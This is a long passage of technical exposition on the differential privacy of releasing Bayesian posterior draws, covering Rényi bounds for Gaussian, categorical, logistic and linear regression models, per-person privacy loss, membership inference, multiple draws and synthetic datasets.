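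If the hospital restricts the mean in the blood-pressure model to between 90 and 150, the range of the clipped readings, the log-ratio for readings of 90 and 150 changes by 16 as θ moves across the interval. The pure guarantee is therefore ε = 16 for any number of patients. Without the restriction there is no pure guarantee, but the posterior draw for 1,600 patients has ε = 0.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so the pure ε is a poor measure of the actual privacy risk in this model.

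### Likelihoods that change smoothly with the record

Dimitrakakis and colleagues start from a distance ρ between datasets, which the analyst chooses. Their first assumption is a Lipschitz condition, meaning a limit on how fast the log-likelihood can change as the data change:

$$|\log p(x\mid\theta)-\log p(y\mid\theta)|\le L\,\rho(x,y)\qquad\text{for all datasets }x,y\text{ and all }\theta$$

By the same two-factor argument, the privacy loss between x and y is then at most 2Lρ(x, y). If ρ counts the records that differ, L is the largest log-ratio that substituting one record can cause. In the logistic regression L = 3, which again gives ε = 6.

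Other distances give similar records more protection than dissimilar ones. In the blood-pressure model with the restricted mean, the log-likelihood changes by at most 0.27 per mmHg. The privacy loss is therefore at most 1.1 for two readings 2 mmHg apart and at most 32 for two readings 60 mmHg apart. An attacker would struggle to work out a patient's exact reading but might still be able to tell a very high reading from a very low one.

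Hu, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Privacy Guarantees in Posterior Sampling under Contamination* that a bound of this kind gives no privacy guarantee when records can be arbitrarily far apart. They find the same limitation in the later work that built on it, including that of Wang and colleagues.

The second assumption of Dimitrakakis and colleagues permits some parameter settings under which the likelihood changes very fast, as long as the prior gives them little weight. Let ℓ(θ) be the smallest L that works at a particular θ. The prior probability that ℓ(θ) ≤ L must be at least 1 − e^(−c(L − L₀)) for every L above some L₀. The guarantee is then of a weaker kind. For any set of draws, the probabilities under the two posteriors differ by at most

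$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{2}\Big(1+2L_0+\frac1c\Big)\rho(x,y)}$$

where C compares the highest likelihood that any θ gives to a dataset with the average likelihood under the prior, and takes the worst case over datasets. This bound plays the role of δ, with ε equal to zero.

At a distance of one, the bound is nearly worthless. C is never below one, so δ always exceeds 0.7. A hospital that published each patient's full record with probability 0.7 would satisfy the same guarantee. For yes/no answers with a symmetric beta prior (a standard family of priors for probabilities), the formula gives a value above one for a dataset of just two records, and the value rises as the dataset grows. Two probabilities can never differ by more than one, so the bound guarantees no privacy in this case.

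Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of the paper, *Differential Privacy for Bayesian Inference through Posterior Sampling* (2017), that the direct guarantees "appear to be very weak for standard conjugate families", the textbook models whose posterior has the same form as the prior. They add that a small change to the prior makes good guarantees easy to obtain.

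### Ordinary models that break the condition

Pure differential privacy requires a bound on the log-ratio. For any given pair of neighbouring datasets, the second factor in the proof doesn't depend on θ, so the privacy loss varies with θ exactly as much as the log-ratio does. If the log-ratio is unbounded, no finite ε can bound the loss.

This happens in one of the simplest models there is, a Gaussian with unknown mean θ and variance 1. Hu and colleagues work out the privacy loss when the prior on θ is Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance 1. If x₁, …, x_n are the records that both datasets share, the loss is

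$$\log\frac{p(\theta\mid R,x)}{p(\theta\mid R,x')}=(x-x')\Big(\theta-\frac{\mu_0+\sum_i x_i}{n+2}\Big)-\frac{x^2-x'^2}{2(n+2)}$$

The loss is unbounded in x, x′ and θ. Clipping the records bounds x and x′ but not θ, so the blood-pressure draw has no pure guarantee.

As in that example, leaving θ unbounded does little harm in practice, because a tiny δ covers the rare draws far from the centre. The sharper accounting methods for unbounded models use this.

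In a model of yes/no answers, the extreme losses are much easier to reach. Take 100 records and a flat prior on θ, the probability of a "yes". If one person answered "yes", the posterior density is 10,100 θ(1 − θ)⁹⁹. If nobody did, it is 101(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. The ratio of the first to the second is

$$100\cdot\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

The ratio grows without limit as θ approaches one and falls to zero as θ approaches zero. A draw of exactly zero, if one could occur, would prove that nobody answered "yes".

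If nobody answered "yes", about 1% of draws fall below 0.0001, and each of these is at least 100 times as probable as it would be if one person had answered "yes". An attacker who saw such a draw and knew the other 99 answers would be almost sure that the last person answered "no". At δ = 10⁻⁶, this pair of datasets alone requires an ε of about 13. Allowing a small δ therefore does not give a useful privacy guarantee here, although it does in the Gaussian model.

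Zheng (2015), in *The Differential Privacy of Bayesian Inference*, proved that a posterior draw for yes/no answers does not satisfy pure differential privacy for any ε. With a positive δ, a guarantee is possible if the prior is strong enough, meaning that it carries the weight of enough imaginary records. The number needed grows more slowly than the dataset, so the real answers still dominate the posterior as the dataset grows.

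Zheng also studied the Gaussian model with known variance. If the readings can take any value, a posterior draw has no privacy guarantee, even with a positive δ. Limiting both the readings and the parameter to a finite range makes a pure guarantee possible, but the range has to be so small that Zheng considers it unrealistic.

Wang and colleagues defend the boundedness assumption as standard in research on differential privacy. They suggest that analysts scale the records down, remove very large ones or give them less weight, which also protects the fit from outliers. This is reasonable when large records are the problem, but it does not help with the yes/no model, where the records are already as small as they can be and the problem comes from parameter values near zero and one.

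### What a single draw costs in accuracy

A draw is a less accurate estimate of the parameters than the centre of the posterior. Wang and colleagues show that, in large datasets, the variance of a single draw around the true value is twice that of the best estimator. Their proof relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that under standard conditions the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose centre is as accurate as any estimator. The width of this Gaussian equals the typical error of its centre. A draw's error is the centre's error plus the draw's random distance from the centre. These two are independent and have equal variance, so the draw's variance is twice the centre's.

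In the blood-pressure example with 1,600 patients, the average has a standard error of 0.375 mmHg, and a posterior draw has a standard error of 0.53 mmHg. The average of 800 patients would be as accurate as the draw, so releasing a draw instead of the average loses as much accuracy as discarding half the data. The loss is never equivalent to discarding more than half, and an error of half a millimetre of mercury is harmless for most purposes. Any posterior draw loses this accuracy, even one with no privacy guarantee.

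The factor of two also assumes that the true parameters lie within the range the model allows. The limits that bound the likelihood can break this assumption. If a disease affects 1% of patients, the logistic regression with scores between −3 and 3 gives every patient a risk of at least 4.7%, however many records the hospital collects. Widening the limits enough to express a 1% risk raises ε from 6 to 9.2.

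## Exact privacy loss of one draw, model by model

A Rényi bound can be much lower than the pure guarantee for bounded likelihoods, and it can exist when there is no pure guarantee. Zhou and Liu derived an exact formula for the Rényi divergence between neighbouring posteriors in any model with independent records.

### The formula

Let P be the posterior from a dataset D and Q the posterior from a neighbouring dataset D′. Define the log-likelihood ratio

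$$c(\theta)=\log p(D\mid\theta)-\log p(D'\mid\theta)$$

The privacy loss of a draw θ is c(θ) plus the constant log[p(D′)/p(D)], where p(D) is the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The likelihood terms for records in both datasets cancel, so c(θ) is log p(x | θ) − log p(x′ | θ) under substitution and log p(x | θ) under removal.

This constant is itself an average over the posterior P. By the definition of c, the likelihood of D′ is e^(−c(θ)) times the likelihood of D, so

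$$p(D')=\int e^{-c(\theta)}\,p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta=p(D)\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}\big[e^{-c(\theta)}\big]$$

Putting the loss into the definition of the Rényi divergence, and taking the constant outside the average, gives

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\log\mathbb E_{P}\big[e^{-c(\theta)}\big]+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb E_{P}\big[e^{(\alpha-1)c(\theta)}\big]$$

Averages of the form E[e^(tc)] are exponential moments of c. The divergence depends on just two of them, at t = −1 and t = α − 1.

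For example, suppose 50 people answered "yes" and 50 answered "no", the prior on the probability θ of a "yes" is flat, and D′ is the same data with one "yes" changed to a "no". Then e^c is θ/(1 − θ), and both averages equal 51/50. At order 2, the divergence is log(1.02²), or about 0.04.

That figure describes one pair of datasets, but a privacy guarantee must cover every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both directions. The analyst therefore needs upper bounds on the two averages that hold for any dataset.

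In *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling*, Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri (2017) had already found a closed formula for exponential families with conjugate priors. In an exponential family, the likelihood depends on the data only through the number of records and the sum of some fixed statistics, such as the number of "yes" answers. They also bounded the divergence for logistic regression and similar models with a Gaussian prior. Zhou and Liu's formula requires neither structure.

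### Categorical answers

The 2017 formula shows why rare answers are a problem. At order α, it uses the normalising constant of a third, hypothetical posterior, which lies on the opposite side of P from Q. If Q contains one more "yes" than P, this hypothetical posterior contains α − 1 fewer than P. The divergence is infinite if its "yes" count, including the prior's contribution, is zero or negative.

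Geumlek and colleagues found that, with a Beta(a, b) prior, a draw has a finite Rényi guarantee only at orders below 1 + min(a, b). Here a and b act as imaginary "yes" and "no" answers. A flat prior has one of each, so the order must be below 2. With δ = 10⁻⁵, Mironov's conversion then gives an ε above 11.5, however many people answer. A Beta(6, 12) prior allows orders below 7. For a Dirichlet prior with any number of categories, Zhou and Liu obtain the same kind of limit, which depends on the smallest prior count.

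A partial data breach can therefore improve the guarantee for everyone else. Geumlek and colleagues point out that records act as part of the prior once they become public. Under a flat prior, if 10 "yes" and 10 "no" answers leak, the limit for the remaining people rises from 2 to 12.

Restricting the probabilities removes the limit on the order. If every category has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, c lies between −log 9 and log 9, an interval of width Δ = 4.39. Zhou and Liu find the largest divergence that any such c can produce. Both exponentials in the formula are convex in c, so moving probability from the middle of the interval to its ends, while keeping the mean of c the same, can only increase the two averages. In the worst case, therefore, c takes only its lowest and highest values. Choosing the worst split between these two values gives

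$$D_\alpha\le\log\frac{(\alpha-1)(v-u)}{\alpha(v-1)}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{v-u}{\alpha(1-u)},\qquad u=e^{-\Delta},\quad v=e^{(\alpha-1)\Delta}$$

At order 2, the worst split is half and half. Each average is then (9 + 1/9)/2 = 4.56, and the bound is log(4.56²) = 3.03, compared with 4.39 for the pure guarantee. If the lowest probability is 30%, the bound is 0.65 and the pure guarantee is 1.70. If it is 1%, they are 7.80 and 9.19. The bound rises towards the pure guarantee as the order grows.

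The bound holds for any prior. One prior that reaches it puts half its weight on θ = 0.1 and half on θ = 0.9. If the data contain equally many of each answer, the posterior equals this prior and the divergence at order 2 is 3.03. With a flat prior on the interval and 50 answers of each kind, the divergence is about 0.04.

For a single draw, the lower Rényi figure has no practical benefit in (ε, δ) terms. Converting 3.03 at order 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε = 14.5, which is worse than the pure ε of 4.39, and higher orders do not help noticeably. The lower figure is useful when an analyst adds up the privacy losses from several releases.

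### A Gaussian mean under substitution

Many models have no limit on c but still rarely produce extreme values of it. Zhou and Liu use the sub-Gaussian condition, which requires a number s such that, for every t,

$$\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{t(c-\bar c)}\big]\le\frac{t^2s^2}{2}$$

where c̄ is the posterior mean of c. In other words, the tails of c are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation s. At t = −1, the first term of the exact formula is at most −c̄ + s²/2. At t = α − 1, the second term is at most c̄ + (α − 1)s²/2. The means cancel, which leaves

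$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)\le\frac{\alpha s^2}{2}$$

This is the divergence between two Gaussians of equal width whose centres are s standard deviations apart. A privacy guarantee uses the largest s that any pair of neighbouring datasets can produce. The bound grows without limit as the order of the divergence increases, so it gives no pure differential privacy guarantee.

When the model is a Gaussian with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ, replacing record x with x′ makes c linear in θ. The posterior of θ is Gaussian, so c is exactly Gaussian and the bound is an equality. With a prior of variance τ², the posterior variance is σ²/(n + σ²/τ²), so the prior counts as σ²/τ² extra records. The standard deviation of c is |x − x′|/(σ√(n + σ²/τ²)).

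Take σ = 1, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and records confined to an interval six standard deviations long. The largest possible s² is 36/(n + 1), so the Rényi bound at order α is κα with κ = 18/(n + 1). Mironov's conversion adds log(1/δ)/(α − 1), which falls as the order rises. The total is smallest at α = 1 + √(log(1/δ)/κ), where

$$\varepsilon=\kappa+2\sqrt{\kappa\log(1/\delta)}$$

For 100 records and δ = 10⁻⁵, κ is 0.178 and log(1/δ) is 11.5, so ε = 0.178 + 2√2.05, or about 3.0.

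| Records | κ | Best order | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 26 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 81 | 0.29 |

Increasing the number of records a hundredfold therefore reduces ε by a factor of about ten. A tighter prior helps mainly with small datasets. Reducing its standard deviation to 0.1 adds the equivalent of 99 records, which lowers ε from 3.0 to 2.1 with 100 records but barely changes it with 10,000.

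The interval is as essential here as in the blood-pressure example, and Geumlek and colleagues suggested clipping the data to enforce it. The clipped data no longer follow the model exactly, but the guarantee still holds.

### Removing a record

Under removal, the two posteriors also differ in width. Suppose there are 100 records and one of them equals the posterior mean μ. Removing it leaves the mean unchanged but raises the posterior variance from 1/101 to 1/100. The ratio of the two densities is

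$$\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}=\sqrt{\frac{101}{100}}\;e^{-(\theta-\mu)^2/2}$$

where P includes the record and Q does not. A draw at the centre is 1.005 times as probable with the record as without it. A draw far from the centre is evidence that the hospital did not use the record. The leak is tiny in this example, with a divergence of about 0.00005 at order 2, but it is never zero.

The ratio P/Q cannot exceed 1.005, so the divergence from P to Q is finite at every order. But Q/P grows without limit as θ moves away from μ, so pure differential privacy fails even for a record in the middle of the data.

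The same growth makes the divergence from Q to P infinite at high orders. Computing it involves averaging (Q/P)^(α−1) over Q, which means integrating e^((α−1)(θ−μ)²/2) against a density proportional to e^(−100(θ−μ)²/2). Once α reaches 101, the first factor grows at least as fast as the second shrinks, and the integral diverges. A draw would have to land about 15 posterior standard deviations from the centre to be even three times as probable without the record as with it, so such draws do not occur in practice.

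For a record that is not at the centre, Zhou and Liu add a term for the shift of the mean. Let h = 1/(n + σ²/τ²) and let r be the distance between the record and the posterior mean. The divergence from the posterior without the record to the one with it is

$$D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac12\log(1-h)-\frac{1}{2(\alpha-1)}\log\frac{1-\alpha h}{1-h}+\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\alpha h}{(1-h)(1-\alpha h)}$$

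when αh is below one, and infinite otherwise. The first two terms come from the change in width and the last from the shift. When αh is small, the whole expression is close to αhr²/(2σ²), plus a much smaller width term of about αh²/4.

Removing a record sometimes gives a larger privacy loss than substituting one. In the example with an interval of length six, 99 records could be at one end and the removed record at the other, almost six standard deviations from the posterior mean. Using r = 6σ as an upper bound, 100 records give ε of about 3.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, slightly more than the 3.0 under substitution.

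The value 3.2 applies only to datasets with at least 100 records. A guarantee for datasets of every size must also cover a dataset with one record, where h = 1/2 and the bound is finite only for orders below 2.

### Logistic regression with a Gaussian prior

In logistic regression, the posterior has no closed form, so Zhou and Liu bound the variation of c from two facts. First, c cannot change quickly with θ. If every feature vector z has length at most R, the log-likelihood of one record changes by at most R when θ moves by one unit. Second, the prior limits the width of the posterior. With a Gaussian prior of variance τ² on each coefficient, the log-posterior curves downward at least as sharply as the log-prior. A standard theorem then implies that a function of θ with slope at most L has sub-Gaussian tails with s at most Lτ.

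The slope of c depends on what changes:

- If only the diagnosis changes, the complicated parts of the two log-likelihoods cancel and c is θ·z or −θ·z. Its slope is at most R, so the Rényi bound is αR²τ²/2.
- If the features change too, the two slopes can add up to 2R, and the bound is 2αR²τ².
- If the hospital removes the record, only one log-likelihood is involved, and the bound is again αR²τ²/2.

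The loss therefore grows with the squared length of the feature vectors and with the prior variance. For R = 1, τ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bounds convert to ε = 5.3 for a changed diagnosis or a removed record and to ε = 11.6 for a full substitution.

Geumlek and colleagues obtained the bound 2αR²τ² in 2017. Their proof uses only the slope limit of 2R, so it covers any substitution, although Zhou and Liu describe the result as limited to changes of label. For a full substitution, the two papers give the same bound. Zhou and Liu's new contribution is a separate, smaller bound for label changes, which they present as a 75% reduction.

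That smaller bound is almost the best possible. Geumlek and colleagues constructed neighbouring datasets that differ in one label and whose divergence at high orders exceeds R²τ²(α − 1)/2, which is only slightly less than the new upper bound. Their construction works for any number of records because everyone else has zeros in the features where the target has non-zero values, so the other records provide no information about the coefficients that the target's record affects. This can happen even in a hospital with a million patients if one patient has a feature that nobody else has.

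More data can help only if it narrows the posterior in every direction. Zhou and Liu note that if the likelihood had a guaranteed minimum curvature, adding it to the prior's curvature could lower the bound. Logistic regression has no such minimum, because a record's likelihood has almost no curvature wherever the predicted probability of the diagnosis is close to 0 or 1.

Even so, the Rényi bound can be far better than the pure one. Geumlek and colleagues used the Adult dataset, which has 32,561 training records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They scaled the feature vectors to length 1 and used a prior variance of 1/(0.001n), or about 0.031. An exact draw then has a Rényi bound of 0.061α, which converts to ε = 1.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The bounded-likelihood theorem requires cutting off the prior. With a cutoff at a distance of 1,000 from zero, it gives a pure ε of 4,000.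 The low Rényi bound depends on a prior whose variance shrinks as the dataset grows. With a fixed prior variance, the bound would be the same for any number of records.

### Linear regression

Suppose the hospital predicts a patient's blood pressure y from features z, with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ and a Gaussian prior of variance τ² on each coefficient. Here the removal formula for the Gaussian mean still applies, but each patient has their own h and r. The residual r is the difference between the patient's blood pressure and the value that the posterior mean predicts. The number h is the patient's leverage:

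$$h=z^{\top}\Big(Z^{\top}Z+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}z$$

where Z is the table of everyone's features. Leverage lies between zero and one and measures how strongly a patient's own blood pressure affects the model's prediction for that patient. It is high for people with unusual combinations of features. The leverages of all patients add up to at most the number of coefficients, so with 30 coefficients and 10,000 patients the average is at most 0.003.

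The following values of the removal formula at order 2 show how leverage and residual combine.

| Leverage | Residual 0 | Residual σ | Residual 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.45 | 3.8 |

A patient loses little privacy if they have high leverage but the model predicts their blood pressure perfectly, or if their blood pressure is surprising but their features are ordinary. The patient with both high leverage and a surprising blood pressure loses about 365 times as much as the one with leverage 0.01 and a residual of σ. High leverage also limits the orders at which the divergence is finite. At a leverage of 0.2, it is finite only for orders below 5.

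If the hospital replaces only the blood pressure, c is Gaussian again, and s² is h(y − y′)²/σ². As the dataset grows, s² falls only if the patient's leverage h falls. In a dataset of any size, leverage can be as high as 1/(1 + σ²/(τ²R²)), because a patient may have features that no one else shares. A guarantee for linear regression that covers all possible datasets therefore does not improve with more records, unlike the guarantee for a Gaussian mean.

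Replacing the features as well adds terms in the square of θ, whose tails are too heavy for the sub-Gaussian condition. Zhou and Liu instead use a weaker, sub-exponential condition, which limits the exponential moments only for t up to some maximum size. This condition gives a finite bound only at low orders, and here it also requires σ² to exceed 4τ²R². Their constants are very loose. With R = 1, τ² = 0.1, σ = 1 and blood pressures scaled to between −3 and 3, the bound for 100 records at order 2 is about 1,200. The bound grows with the square of the number of records because the proof uses a crude limit on the size of the posterior mean.

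### The privacy of one person in one dataset

An ordinary patient's loss is smaller than the worst-case guarantee, which is a reason to measure privacy for each person separately. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Yu-Xiang Wang, 2017) defines such a measure. It applies the inequality from ordinary differential privacy to one fixed dataset and one target person. Taking the worst case over all datasets and targets gives the standard definition. Composition and post-processing still hold for each person separately.

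For linear regression, the privacy loss can be written in terms of a model fitted without the target. Let e be the target's residual under that model, and let g = h/(1 − h) be the leverage calculated from the other people's features. If the hospital did not use the target's record, the log of how much more probable the draw is without the record than with it is

$$\log\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}=-\frac12\log(1+g)+\frac{g\,e^2}{2\sigma^2(1+g)}+\sqrt g\,\frac{e}{\sigma}\,u+\frac{g\,u^2}{2}$$

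where u is a standard Gaussian variable that depends on the draw. With probability at least 1 − δ, the size of u is below √(2 log(2/δ)), and inserting this limit gives an ε for the target. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the patient with leverage 0.01 and residual σ has ε of about 0.6. The patient with leverage 0.2 and residual 3σ has ε of about 13.6, even though the hospital publishes the same draw for both.

*Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (2018) restates Wang's bound with smaller constants on the two terms that involve u. These constants are too small for the bound to hold in general. When leverage is close to zero and the two posteriors are one standard deviation apart, the printed formula gives ε = 4.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but the exact value is 4.9. The error does not change how the bound depends on leverage and residual.

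When the features are well spread out, everyone has low leverage. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* shows that a posterior draw then gives (ε, δ) protection to any target and is almost as accurate as theory allows. In the paper's simulations, considering only the people in the dataset improved the privacy-accuracy trade-off by several orders of magnitude.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, found that the same two quantities matter for models with no randomness of their own. They studied ordinary least squares, which always returns the same coefficients for the same data. Their attacker sees the model's squared error on the target and does not know the other records, which they treat as random draws from a Gaussian population. They compared the target's expected error when the model was trained without the target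 and when it was trained with the target. To a first approximation, the difference is

$$\frac{2\,\bar h\,\epsilon^2}{n-p}$$

where n is the number of records and p the number of features. The population leverage h̄ is the squared distance of the target's features from the population mean, measured in standard deviations and allowing for correlations, and ϵ is the target's error under the true coefficients. With 30 features and 1,030 records, an average person with h̄ = 30 and ϵ = σ has a gap of about 0.06σ². Someone with h̄ = 60 and ϵ = 3σ has a gap of about σ². Both gaps shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n.

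The randomness of a posterior draw hides the target even from an attacker who knows every other record. But in the least-squares model, only the attacker's uncertainty about the other records protects the target. An attacker who knew them all could fit the model with and without the target and see which fit matched the release.

Dorseuil and colleagues extended the calculation to neural networks by treating the last layer as a linear model and computing leverage from its inputs. This requires only one trained network, whereas the strongest attacks require many. Their score identified the records most vulnerable to those attacks better than loss or gradient size did. It ranks people by risk, which helps auditors decide whom to test, but it does not bound anyone's ε.

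### Why the computed loss is sensitive

A hospital that publishes its patients' largest privacy loss to show that its draw is safe can expose someone by doing so, because leverage and residuals depend on the private records. Suppose one feature marks carriers of a rare mutation, the prior is weak, and the other features are irrelevant. Each carrier's leverage is then about one divided by the number of carriers. If the hospital announces that the highest leverage is 0.5, an attacker who already knows of one carrier learns that there is a second.

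Releasing the draw only if the highest leverage is below some threshold has the same problem, because the hospital's decision reveals whether the leverage is below that threshold. Zhou and Liu avoid this by taking the worst case over all permitted datasets. Their bound for the Gaussian mean under removal needs a limit on the distance between any record and the posterior mean, which they derive from the range of permitted values rather than the actual records.

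Deleting the most exposed patients does not solve the problem either. Dorseuil and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this often exposes new people. In the mutation example, deleting one of the two carriers raises the other's leverage from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

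## Releasing several draws, averages, predictions or synthetic data

Each independent draw from a posterior is a separate release, so N draws have N times the pure privacy loss of one draw. For models that meet the Lipschitz condition of Dimitrakakis and colleagues, the total is 2LN. The logistic regression with scores between −3 and 3 has ε = 6 for one draw, so it has ε = 60 for ten.

Adding Rényi bounds gives a lower total than adding pure ε values, because it does not assume that every draw has its most revealing outcome. For yes/no answers with a probability between 30% and 70%, 100 draws have a pure ε of 170. Zhou and Liu's Rényi bounds convert to an ε of about 73 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is still far too high to protect anyone.

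### Many draws from a Gaussian posterior

Suppose the posterior is Gaussian and replacing one record moves its centre by m posterior standard deviations. The combined log-ratio of N draws then depends only on their average. Averaging shrinks the random spread by a factor of √N but leaves the gap between the two possible centres unchanged, so the attacker sees a separation of exactly m√N standard deviations of the average.

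Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove a more general rule in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. They give a release the rating μ if its outputs on any two neighbouring datasets are no easier to tell apart than two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by μ. Releases rated μ₁, …, μ_N have a combined rating of √(μ₁² + … + μ_N²), even if the analyst chooses each release after seeing the earlier ones.

In the example with 100 records of variance 1, two records at distance 1 give m = 0.0995.

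| Draws | Separation | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Members caught at 0.1% | Smallest ε for this pair at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.3% | 0.14% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 2.2% | 0.28% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 9% | 1.8% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.15 | 79% | 52% | 19 |

Dong and colleagues call a separation of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private. The example reaches these levels at about 25, 100 and 900 draws. For records 10 apart, one draw is borderline. With ten times as many records, this model allows ten times as many draws at the same separation.

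The table assumes that the attacker knows the other 99 records. Extra draws help much less if the attacker knows only the population, because they remove the sampling randomness but not the uncertainty about the other records. With unlimited draws, this attacker identifies 1.3% of members at distance 1, compared with 1.2% from one draw. At distance 30, unlimited draws raise the share from 42% to about 75%.

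### Posterior means and long-run averages

As N grows, the average of the draws approaches the posterior mean. A hospital that publishes the exact posterior mean therefore reveals as much about the posterior's centre as infinitely many draws would. In the 100-record example, the posterior mean is the sum of the records divided by 101. An attacker who knows 99 of the records can multiply the mean by 101 and subtract the known records to recover the last one exactly.

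Releasing the posterior mean provides no differential privacy because the mean has no randomness. If S contains only the value that dataset D produces, the output is in S with probability one under D and zero under any neighbouring dataset with a different posterior mean, so the definition can be satisfied only with δ = 1, whatever ε is. Dimitrakakis and colleagues make the same point about any deterministic best response to a query.

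Rounding does not restore the guarantee. In the blood-pressure example with 1,600 patients, one patient moves the mean by at most 0.0375 mmHg, so a mean rounded to the nearest 0.1 usually stays the same. But a dataset with a mean of 120.04 can have a neighbour with a mean of 120.06, and these round to 120.0 and 120.1.

An average over a long sampler run has nearly the same problem, since it converges to the exact posterior mean. Bertazzi and colleagues therefore add noise to the average of a statistic f over the run:

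$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}f(\theta_t)+\text{Laplace noise of scale }\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here η bounds the difference between the averages from two neighbouring datasets. For the proof, both runs may use the same random numbers. If the averages then differ by at most η with probability at least 1 − δ̃, the noisy average is (ε, δ̃)-differentially private.

In the blood-pressure model, a draw is the posterior centre plus a random offset. If both sets of draws use the same offsets, their averages differ only by the shift of the centre, so η = 0.0375 and δ̃ = 0. At ε = 0.53, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 mmHg. A noisy average of 100 draws is typically about 0.11 mmHg from the posterior mean, compared with 0.375 mmHg for a single draw. The single draw also has the same ε only at δ = 10⁻⁶. If people need only the posterior mean, the noisy average is the better release.

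Matching two runs in this way is difficult for most samplers, so Bertazzi and colleagues also give conditions that are easier to check:

- For every dataset, the run's average is within C of the exact posterior expectation with probability at least 1 − δ̃.
- The exact expectations for neighbouring datasets differ by at most γ.

Two averages can then differ by at most 2C + γ, unless either one is more than C from the exact value it estimates. Setting η = 2C + γ gives (ε, 2δ̃ − δ̃²) privacy. For 10,000 independent blood-pressure draws and a total δ of 10⁻⁶, C is about 0.019, so η is 0.075 and the noise doubles. A longer run lowers C but not γ.

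The condition on C must hold for every possible dataset, so showing that the sampler converged on the hospital's own data is not enough. The condition on γ fails in the blood-pressure model if the hospital does not clip the readings. Each further statistic the hospital releases needs its own noise and adds to the privacy loss.

### Unlimited output from one draw

Predictions and synthetic records made from a released draw are post-processing, so they add no privacy loss, however many there are. The hospital can also keep the draw secret and use it to answer questions, which loses no more privacy than publishing it would.

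Dimitrakakis and colleagues build a query system on this principle. It takes N draws once and answers each query with the response that has the highest average utility over those draws. Users may choose queries after seeing earlier answers, but they can learn no more than the set of draws. The loss in utility from using a finite sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Halving the utility loss therefore takes four times as many draws, which quadruples the pure privacy loss.

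A system that takes a fresh draw for every query has no such limit. Suppose it uses each draw to generate a random yes/no prediction for the same patient. A user who asks 10,000 times can average the answers to estimate the model's posterior predictive probability to within about half a percentage point. Like the posterior mean, that probability is an exact function of the training data.

The same distinction applies to synthetic records. In the 100-record example, suppose the hospital generates 100,000 synthetic records from one draw. For records at distance 1, the attacker still identifies no more than 1.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If the hospital takes a fresh draw for each synthetic record, the attacker identifies about 78%. A single synthetic record reveals little about the draw behind it, so 100,000 records from separate draws leak only about as much as 1,000 published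 draws.

### Why statisticians want several synthetic datasets

With only one draw, analysts cannot see how much the data would have changed with another. Suppose the hospital uses one blood-pressure draw to generate 1,600 synthetic patients. An analyst who treats them as real calculates a standard error of 0.375 mmHg for the mean. But the choice of real patients, the draw and the choice of synthetic patients contribute equally to the variance of the actual error, so its standard deviation is 0.65 mmHg. The analyst's 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only 74% of the time.

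Multiple imputation, a method developed for missing data, addresses this by creating several datasets and comparing them. Nombo and Charest (2024), in *Inference With Combining Rules From Multiple Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets*, describe the rules for synthetic data. The analyst computes an estimate from each of m datasets and averages them. The variance of the result is

$$T=\bar u+\frac{b}{m}$$

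where ū is the average of the variances calculated within the datasets, and b is the variance of the estimates between datasets.

If five blood-pressure datasets each come from a separate draw, T matches the true variance on average. If all five come from the same draw, b does not include that draw's error, so the true variance is 1.8 times T and a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about 85% of the time. Nombo and Charest warn that generating every dataset from one private model leaves out the uncertainty about the model, which can be large under differential privacy.

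The privacy loss of m datasets can be calculated as mε. Releasing only five limits this loss, although some studies use 20. The loss grows more slowly than mε for Gaussian draws. Five blood-pressure draws have ε = 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.53 for one. This increase seems reasonable in exchange for usable error bars in a dataset of this size.

The combining rules do not work for every generator. Nombo and Charest tested them with six private generators and found them accurate when the estimates had little bias and the variation between datasets captured the privacy noise. The rules worked with COPULA-SHIRLEY, a generator based on statistical copulas, but its privacy proof contains an error that neither Nombo and Charest nor the generator's designers could fix.

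Bayesian analysts can instead compute a posterior from each synthetic dataset and mix the results. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2023) prove in *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* that this mixture approaches the correct posterior as the number and size of the datasets grow, provided that the analyst's model is compatible with the one that generated the data. The synthetic datasets must be larger than the original. In the blood-pressure model, the mean of a very large synthetic dataset almost equals the draw that generated it, so the analyst can recover each draw almost exactly. The privacy accounting must therefore treat each large dataset as a published draw.

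The data holder can release many datasets without this growing loss by first publishing a noisy summary with differential privacy, then sampling parameters from the posterior given only that summary. This works because every draw is post-processing of the summary. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) combines this approach with multiple imputation so that the error bars account for the privacy noise.

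### How many draws an attacker needs

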